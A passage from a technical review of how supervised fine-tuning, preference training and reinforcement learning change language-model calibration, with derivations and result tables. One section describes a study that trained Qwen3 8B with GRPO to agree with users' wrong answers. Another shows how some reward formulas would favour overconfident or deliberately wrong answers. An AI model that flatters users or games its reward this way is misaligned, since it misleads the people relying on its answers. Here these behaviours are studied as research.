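If this account is right, overconfidence should grow fastest on training questions the model can already answer, since raising its confidence is almost the only way left to reduce the loss on them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested how a model's existing knowledge affects its calibration. They sorted the training questions of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, into known and unknown by checking the model's repeated answers before training. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each of six equal-sized training sets, with ratios of unknown to known questions from 5:0 to 0:5.

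Calibration got worse as the share of known questions in the training data rose, even when the ratio of unknown to known questions went only from 5:0 to 4:1. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. With only known questions, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. With only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. On questions from outside the training task, the model trained on known questions ended with an average confidence above 85% for both right and wrong answers. Its confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.85).

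The mix also affected calibration with other datasets, with Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and when the researchers updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiments show the effect of a further round of SFT, not of the first round after pretraining.

Removing the known questions from a training set did not reliably improve calibration. Deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another science benchmark, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Training on new facts can also lead models to make up answers, according to earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite.

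### Label smoothing

Another approach is to keep the data and change the target. Ordinary SFT asks for a probability of 1 on the target token and 0 on every other token. *Label smoothing* mixes this target with a uniform distribution over all $K$ possibilities. With a smoothing rate $\beta$ and a correct answer $y$, the new target for possibility $k$ is

$$t_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

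where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. With four possibilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the correct one has a target of $0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925$ and each of the others has 0.025.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions equal the target, so the best confidence is now 0.925 instead of 1. If the wrong options share the remaining probability equally, the loss falls from 0.353 at a confidence of 0.9 to 0.349 at 0.925, then rises to 0.437 at 0.99. In a language model, $K$ is the vocabulary size, often more than 100,000 tokens, so the correct token's target is barely above 0.9 and every other token's is tiny.

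Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and found the tuned versions visibly overconfident. They then ran SFT on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. The table gives the resulting ECE on MMLU, first without smoothing and then with it.

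| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing reduced the error in all nine cases and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. The choice of training data also had a large effect. Without smoothing, Llama 3 8B's ECE was three times as high after fine-tuning on Alpaca as after fine-tuning on OpenHermes. Results on two other benchmarks are similar, although the HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

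Smoothing did less for small models with large vocabularies. Among Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the same data, it helped at 8 billion parameters, less at 3 billion and less still at 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the last layer of the network, which turns an internal vector of length $D$ (the hidden size) into a score for each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary. They show that the scores, taken together, can't exceed $\rho\sqrt{D}$ in length, where $\rho$ depends on the size of the weights and of the vector's entries. Limited scores mean that the model can't put all its probability on one token. Its output always has some minimum entropy, roughly proportional to

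$$|V|\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}$$

This minimum rises with the vocabulary size and falls quickly as the hidden size grows. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very overconfident. Smoothing only pulls predictions towards a uniform distribution, so it has little overconfidence to correct in such a model and can't help if the model is underconfident.

How much this explains depends on $\rho$. With a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,000, about the dimensions of the smallest Llama 3 model, the minimum entropy is practically zero if $\rho$ is 1 and becomes large only when $\rho$ is around 0.25. Gemma 2 2B also fits the theory poorly. It has a small hidden size and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it was the most miscalibrated model in the table. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its *softcapping*, a function that limits how large the scores can get, which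 they say makes overconfidence possible. However, their formula implies that limiting the scores should raise the minimum entropy and make overconfidence harder. The pattern observed across the Llama models holds regardless of the theory, but the theory doesn't reliably predict which small models smoothing will help.

Smoothing also caps confidence at the same level for every question, easy or hard. Wang and colleagues found that task accuracy fell when they applied a calibration penalty to all their training data, and concluded that the penalty interfered with learning the unknown material. Their method, CogCalib, applies the penalty only to questions the model already knows. During training, CogCalib treats a question as known if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff, and it updates the cutoff as the model learns. This quick test agreed with their slower test, based on repeated answers,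 about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 84% on open-ended ones.

On OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.112 after ordinary SFT and 0.025 after CogCalib with label smoothing as the penalty. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Temperature scaling, applied after training, only reduced ECE to 0.099. Wang and colleagues report that CogCalib reduced this model's ECE by an average of 57% across seven tasks. The improvement was proportionally smaller on unfamiliar subjects. When the model trained on OpenBookQA answered psychology questions, CogCalib lowered its ECE from 0.234 to 0.148, which is still poor.

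### Confidence in the model's own answers

People usually use a fine-tuned model through a *chat template*, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of the template from that of the training. They tested six base models on MMLU questions, and tested the instruction-tuned version of each with and without its template. They measured confidence using the token probabilities of the four answer letters.

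| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised ECE by 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 points, and the template raised them by a further 0.027 and 1.1 points. The developers trained these models further after SFT, so SFT is not responsible for the whole increase in ECE. These ECE values are based on the model's confidence in all four options rather than only its chosen one, so they aren't comparable with those of Huang and colleagues.

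The base models were not well calibrated, however, when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Their ECE was between 0.17 and 0.52, and it was higher in every tuned version.

The researchers then showed each tuned model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the token "true", a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers by 16, 18 and 27 points respectively, and ECE was higher by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261. If the models had mainly been deferring to the user, they would have been more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the higher confidence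 an *ownership bias* and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

In ordinary use that inference would be partly reasonable, because a model normally replies with the answer it considers most likely. It was not reasonable in the multiple-choice experiment, because the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, and three of them were wrong. This may make the effect on calibration look larger than it is in practice. When MMLU questions were asked without listed options, ECE did rise less, by 0.063, 0.148 and 0.181. The position of the answer also may not explain the whole gap, because the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. The effect had the same direction on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, where confidence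 rose by 8, 11 and 22 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. After the model answers, the user pastes the question and answer into a new prompt, as part of their own message, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This lowers the model's confidence, but the model remains overconfident. Its confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured it, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's replies, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

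## What do preference training and reinforcement learning do to calibration?

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an answer to imitate. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead raise the probability of answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Both usually make a model more confident, often by more than its accuracy improves.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that RLHF made its calibration worse. Few developers have published such comparisons since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) looked at the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The evidence below therefore comes from open models with 14 billion parameters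 or fewer.

### How a reward changes an answer's probability

RLHF usually pursues a high average reward while keeping the model close to a *reference model*, the version that existed before this stage of training. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives the standard objective. For a single question, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model, and $r(y)$ its reward. Training then maximises

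$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every $\pi(y)$ must be zero, once a constant $\mu$ (a Lagrange multiplier) accounts for the fact that the probabilities add up to 1:

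$$r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\mu=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales.

Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 60% and has a reward of 1, and the only alternative has a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first answer's weight becomes $0.6 \times e^2 = 4.43$ and the other's stays at 0.4, so the first answer's new probability is $4.43/4.83$, or 92%. With $\beta = 1$ it would be 80%, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it would be 99.6%.

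Whether 92% is too high depends on what the reward measures. If people prefer answers of this kind for their style, and 60% of them are right, the model's original 60% confidence was calibrated and its new confidence is 32 points too high. If the reward instead always goes to the right answer, the model's confidence in its original top answer rises to 92% on the questions where that answer was right. On the others, its confidence in the right answer rises from 40% to 83%. The model's top answer is now always right but its confidence is below 100%, so it is underconfident on these questions. The reward causes overconfidence when it tracks something other than correctness, or when the model also becomes more confident on questions it can't answer.

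In the first case, the same reward raises a confidence of 60% to 92%, 80% to 97% and 95% to 99%. The model's answers stay in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change.

### Preference collapse

Even a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly can lead to overconfidence. Reward models usually represent the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If 60% of people prefer A, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the formula above gives a trained probability for A of $\sigma(0.405/\beta)$. This equals the 60% preference rate only if $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 98%.

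DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. Its loss for a pair of answers is $-\ln\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. If the dataset holds only one person's choice for each pair, the loss also pushes the model towards complete certainty in that choice, just as SFT does with a single target answer.

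Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this *preference collapse* in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. They tested three models trained with DPO and one, Vicuna 7B, that they describe as trained with RLHF, using questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and the medical benchmark MedMCQA. All four models were overconfident, with an ECE between 0.14 and 0.20.

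These models aren't a fair sample of preference-trained models, because Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B, partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. They also inferred the link to preference collapse from the models' overconfidence, without measuring whether the models with the strongest collapse were the worst calibrated.

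Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the letter of the correct answer. They trained each model for five passes over 3,000 questions and tested it on 2,000 others from the same benchmarks. The table compares the resulting ECE with the ECE after two standard remedies.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | CFT | Accuracy, before → CFT |
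|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

CFT has the lowest ECE in every row, but ECE uses only the confidence in the chosen option. When Xiao and colleagues computed calibration error over all four options, temperature scaling had a lower error than CFT on all four models. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark they hadn't used in training, each method had the lower ECE on two models. CFT largely preserved the benefits of preference training. GPT-4 chose the replies from after CFT over those from before it between 46% and 62% of the time.

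Xiao and colleagues also propose a limit on what such repairs can achieve, which is the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model of a given kind can reach. By definition, a model above this threshold can't become calibrated without losing accuracy. They argue that a model below it can, but nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a real model. In their example of the conflict between accuracy and calibration, they trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the answers, and accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor. When they added a penalty that pulled the confidence in each bin towards that bin's accuracy, ECE stayed between 0.05 and 0.10, with an accuracy of 60% for Vicuna and 83% to 85% for the other models.

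### Counting confident errors

ECE averages over all answers, so it can hide a small number of mistakes made with near certainty. A user who checks only low-confidence answers will miss these mistakes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted them in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, using 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They call an answer a confident error if it is wrong and the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95.

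The geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the penalty for length, but it differs from the model's confidence in the whole answer. A ten-token answer with a probability of 95% for each token counts as confident, although the probability of the full text is only about 60%. A reply in a full sentence also contains many predictable words, which can raise the mean even if the model assigns a low probability to the one name that matters.

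Each table cell gives the base model's figure first, then the tuned model's. The share of confident answers that were right is calculated from Huang and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Confident errors | Confident answers that were right | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
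| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the tuned models gave far more confident answers, both right and wrong. The share of confident answers that were right is a better guide to how far a user can trust them, and it fell in every pair. ECE rose by more than 0.24 in every pair. Overall accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, but that can explain a rise in ECE of at most about 0.1.

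Huang and colleagues then removed the chat template and gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral 7B, from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B and from 924 to 378 in Qwen3 8B, compared with 63, 18 and 92 in the base models. Removing the template therefore eliminated 49%, 85% and 66% of the increase. The changed weights account for about half of the increase in Mistral and less in the other two, although Huang and colleagues conclude that they account for most of it. On multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template matters much less than the training. This may be because a template can change the length and wording of a free-text answer but not of a single letter.

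The exact ratios are also uncertain. Qwen3 8B with its template made 1,768 confident errors in the first experiment and 924 in the second, on what should be the same questions.

To see which training stage is responsible, Huang and colleagues compared a series of Llama 3.1 8B models saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR. By their account, SFT made the model less uncertain about the first token of its answer, and preference training then widened the gap between the scores of the top token and the other tokens, which pushed wrong answers above the 0.95 cutoff. This fits the Mistral results of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the version with SFT alone.

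If growing margins are the cause, limiting them should help. Huang and colleagues changed the DPO loss to cap the margin at a level that depends on the model's uncertainty. With Mistral 7B and several passes over the training data, this reduced confident errors by up to 35%, or 850 errors, compared with ordinary DPO.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours certainty

RLVR gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Many developers leave out the KL term, and Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) followed this practice in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* because it has become common.

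Suppose that a model faces many similar questions with two options, that option A is right on 60% of them, and that the model can't tell which ones. If it answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

The expected reward rises linearly with $q$, so it is highest at $q = 1$, whereas the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining would be lowest at $q = 0.6$. Maximizing the reward therefore moves the model from a calibrated 60% to 100% on an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. A KL term would keep the optimum below 100%. With the original 60% as the reference, the optimum is 69% for $\beta = 0.5$ and 92% for $\beta = 0.1$.

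Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) present a more general proof in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They show that, for a question with a known answer, the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response. A model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns just as much, so their claim that every optimum puts all the probability on a single response is wrong. However, every optimum does give wrong answers a probability of zero.

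The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same question. Each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and it stops only when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times is therefore not corrected. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the reward also doesn't depend on confidence, so a wrong answer gets the same reward at 99% confidence as at 51%.

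Tomihari offers one possible reason why certainty would spread to questions outside the training set. A language model turns each context into an internal vector, and training on one context changes the predictions in other contexts according to how similar their vectors are. These vectors tend to be similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5 3B, where 1 means the same direction. Tomihari proves that, when the similarity is positive, one part of each rewarded update boosts the sampled token more than any other, even in unrelated contexts. The model mostly samples tokens to which it already gives high probability, so rewarding them makes its predictions sharper. But the proof covers only one of the two parts of an update, and only responses with a positive reward, whereas GRPO also uses negative advantages, which balance the positive ones in each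 group.

### What RLVR does to the answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, or OpenAI Moderation, where the model must label a prompt as safe or unsafe. They also tested each model on a second dataset of the same type. They measured confidence as the probability of the token for the final choice. The table gives the average ECE of the three models.

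| Test set | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.226 | 0.074 | 0.187 | 0.131 |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.030 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.113 | 0.076 |
| XSTest (not in training) | 0.189 | 0.090 | 0.153 | 0.103 |
| Average accuracy | 80.1% | 83.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% |

The models were far more overconfident after GRPO than after SFT, but they were already overconfident before GRPO, giving nearly every answer a probability close to 1. When a model is always certain, its ECE equals its error rate, so ECE falls whenever accuracy rises. With GRPO, average ECE fell by 5.0 points while accuracy rose by 5.9, and confidence hardly changed.

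To find out why GRPO doesn't correct this, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each training question before training. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave its final choice a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and almost none of these had moderate confidence. Even if more had, a reward based only on whether the answer was right would not have favoured them for it.

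A second experiment explains the extreme probabilities. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The model therefore copies the conclusion of the reasoning into the final token without independently checking whether that conclusion is right.

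This finding concerns confidence measured from the probability of the final answer token. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, reasoning to A seven times and to B three times, and each time gives the final token a probability of 0.99. The token probabilities suggest near certainty, while the agreement rate is 70%. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model produces, so only repeated sampling reveals it. The high ECE in the table therefore doesn't contradict the finding of Müller and colleagues that agreement between responses can be well calibrated.

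Yaldiz and colleagues' own method keeps GRPO for the reasoning but trains the final token with cross-entropy. The target is full confidence if the answer is right and equal probabilities for all the options if it is wrong. This reduced ECE in all 12 comparisons with ordinary GRPO, with little loss of accuracy. However, the target leaves some overconfidence. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options, the loss is lowest at a confidence of $p + (1-p)/K$. For example, with two options and answers that are right 80% of the time, this confidence is 90%.

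### Does RLVR make calibration worse?

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on mathematics. After training, its confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult competition. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues still conclude that calibration got worse, because the *positive calibration error*, which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

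By their formula, positive calibration error is a part of ECE and so can't be larger than it, yet 0.362 is larger than 0.248. They may have averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins. In that case, the error grew among answers that were already overconfident, while the average over all answers shrank. Both figures can be correct, but positive calibration error may matter more to a user who wants to know how misleading the model is on difficult problems, and ECE to one who wants the average error.

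Reinforcement learning doesn't always damage calibration, even when the reward seems designed to. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B to agree with users who suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. The model gained 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 point for contradicting the user, and gained up to half a point more for words such as "definitely". Its ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103 after this training, compared with 0.097 before it and 0.099 for a version trained with SFT on correct answers.

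Despite the paper's title, chance alone would often produce differences this large (p = 0.38 and 0.41). The 95% interval around each ECE is about 0.05 wide, roughly eight times the largest difference. Sahoo acknowledges this and suggests that the training was too short to overcome the model's resistance. Before training, the model had corrected the user's mistake in two of the three conversations he checked. The study also kept a KL term with $\beta = 0.1$. It measured calibration on ordinary questions in which no user suggested an answer, so it doesn't show what happens to confidence when a user presses the model to agree.

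### Rewards for calibrated confidence

If the reward ignores confidence, one solution is to have the model state its confidence after each answer and to reward the number as well. The result depends on the formula. Let $c$ be the stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For answers that are right with probability $p$, the expected Brier penalty is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, the same formula as for repeated samples, so it is lowest at $c = p$. Sahoo proposes, but doesn't test, a penalty equal to the absolute error $|c-y|$. Its expected value is

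$$p(1-c)+(1-p)c=p+(1-2p)c$$

This is a straight line in $c$. Between $c = 0$ and $c = 1$, it falls if the answer is more likely right than wrong and rises if the answer is more likely wrong. The table gives both penalties for $p = 0.6$.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
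| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Penalizing the absolute error trains a model that is right 60% of the time to claim 100% confidence, which is the overconfidence the penalty is supposed to prevent.

The formula also affects which answers the model gives. Suppose the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty in both cases. A model that states $c = p$ then earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If absolute error replaces the Brier penalty, any answer with $p$ below one half earns an average of zero when the stated confidence is zero, so the model has no reason to look for a better answer unless it can find one with $p$ above one half. A logarithmic penalty, although also a proper scoring rule, can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. The wrong answer earns zero with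 a stated confidence of zero, while an answer with an even chance of being right earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average.

RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues (2025), adds the Brier penalty to the reward for correctness. Ma and colleagues compared it with their own method, DCPO, in which the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence in the answer. The reward for correctness applies only to the tokens before the marker, and the reward for confidence applies only to those after it. The table gives averages over the five mathematics benchmarks.

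| Training | Reading of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Both methods reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence by about two thirds or more. RLCR also made stated confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.609 before training to 0.753, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it to 0.532.

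Ma and colleagues separate the rewards for accuracy and calibration because they believe the two goals conflict. They argue that when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers, training for accuracy raises its confidence further, while calibration requires lowering it. Their proof considers only changes in confidence, although raising accuracy would also narrow the gap between the two. Their strongest evidence is an experiment that changed DCPO only by applying both rewards to the whole response. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. It is less clear how much RLCR reduces accuracy. Its accuracy is 3.9 points below that of ordinary GRPO, but only 0.9 points below that of GRPO models that also had to state their confidence.

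DCPO itself uses the absolute error between the stated confidence and a blend of the response's own result and the success rate of its group of eight. If the two are weighted equally and the success rate is 60%, the target is 80% for right responses and 30% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart then does best by always saying 80%, which is too high but better than 100%. If the target were the group's success rate alone, the best confidence to state would be exactly 60%.

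The experimental results didn't match this analysis. ECE was 0.209 with the success rate alone, 0.138 with single results alone and 0.128 with the blend. One possible reason is that a model that can recognise many of its mistakes may state 0% or 100% and still have a low ECE, because it usually picks the correct extreme. A target based on the group gives every response to a question the same value, so it doesn't teach the model to recognise which of its responses are wrong.

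A good reward formula is also not enough if the model always gives the same confidence. Gemma 3 4B, for example, almost always gave near-maximum confidence in Cacioli's trivia experiment, and reinforcement learning can't reward moderate confidence that the model never outputs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* therefore proposes a round of SFT before reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT, with confidence targets spread over the whole scale. CalibSFT trains the model to give a confidence for both right and wrong responses, but to imitate the reasoning and answers of only the right ones.

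### Why studies disagree about supervised fine-tuning

Yaldiz and colleagues found that SFT greatly improved calibration, and Xiao and colleagues found the same for CFT, a form of SFT. Sahoo found no clear change. But the experiments on label smoothing and on known questions in the previous section showed that SFT can make a model overconfident.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well calibrated the models were before SFT. Those of Yaldiz and of Xiao were very overconfident. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes, so an overconfident model can reduce its loss most easily by becoming less certain. A calibrated model would not reduce its loss on new questions this way, and further training on questions it already answers correctly can only raise its confidence.

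The amount of training also matters. In Xiao and colleagues' study, a short round of SFT on the answer letters improved calibration, while SFT on both the questions and the answer letters raised accuracy to 90% but left the model poorly calibrated.

The studies also trained models to produce different kinds of output. Yaldiz and colleagues' SFT models learned to give only the answer token, while their GRPO models reasoned first. A final token after reasoning mostly copies the conclusion, so some of SFT's advantage may come from the missing reasoning and not from the loss. Developers who use SFT to turn a base model into an assistant train it on whole replies, where the tokens that decide the answer are a small part of the loss. These differences occur together, so the published comparisons don't show how much each one contributes.

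## When does fine-tuning move the threshold and leave discrimination alone?

Fine-tuning can make a model more confident, or readier to act, without changing how well it tells one case from another. This can still harm users, but the model still ranks cases the same way, so adjusting a single number is often enough to correct the problem.

### Rescaling confidence without reordering it

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 60% confidence and 50 with 80% confidence. If 60% of the first group and 80% of the second are right, its ECE is zero. The 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs and the same confidence in 1,000. Ties count as half, so AUROC is $(800 + 500)/2{,}100 = 0.62$.

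Now suppose fine-tuning leaves every answer as it was but doubles the log-odds of every confidence. The log-odds of a confidence $c$ are $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and doubling them gives a new confidence of

$$c' = \frac{c^2}{c^2+(1-c)^2}$$

A confidence of 60% becomes 69%, and 80% becomes 94%. ECE rises from zero to 0.12, but AUROC stays at 0.62 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which hasn't changed.

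Before fine-tuning, a user who accepted only answers with more than 65% confidence would accept 50 of the 100 answers, and 80% of those were right. After fine-tuning, the same user would accept all 100, and 70% of them are right.

### Refitting a cutoff or a temperature

This user could raise the cutoff from 65% to 78%, which is what 65% becomes when its log-odds double. A developer could instead correct the confidences by dividing the model's raw scores by a temperature. On a question with two options, the log-odds equal the difference between the two raw scores, so a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds and restores the original 60% and 80%. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on questions with known answers.

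When questions have more than two options, changing the temperature can slightly change how they rank by the model's confidence. Suppose the options on one question have probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and those on another have 48%, 26% and 26%. The model is slightly more confident in its top answer to the first question. At a temperature of 0.5, its confidence becomes 51% on the first question and 63% on the second. AUROC can therefore change slightly on multiple-choice questions, even though the model's top answer to each question stays the same.

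Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that their large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that versions trained with RLHF looked very badly calibrated. Dividing the RLHF models' scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. The fact that one temperature worked for all three suggests that training had changed the scale of the model's confidence in much the same way across tasks.

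The formula for RLHF's optimum in the previous section shows when a temperature would undo the training exactly. Training multiplies the reference probability of answer $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reward happened to rise in proportion to the log probability that the reference model already gave the answer, so that $r(y) = k\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the trained model would be

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+k/\beta}$$

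This is the reference model sampled at a lower temperature, and a temperature of $1 + k/\beta$ reverses the change. A temperature of 2.5 corresponds to $k/\beta = 1.5$. There is no reason to expect real rewards to follow this rule closely, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair. They published only calibration curves for this experiment, which don't show whether the RLHF models ranked their answers as well as the base models did.

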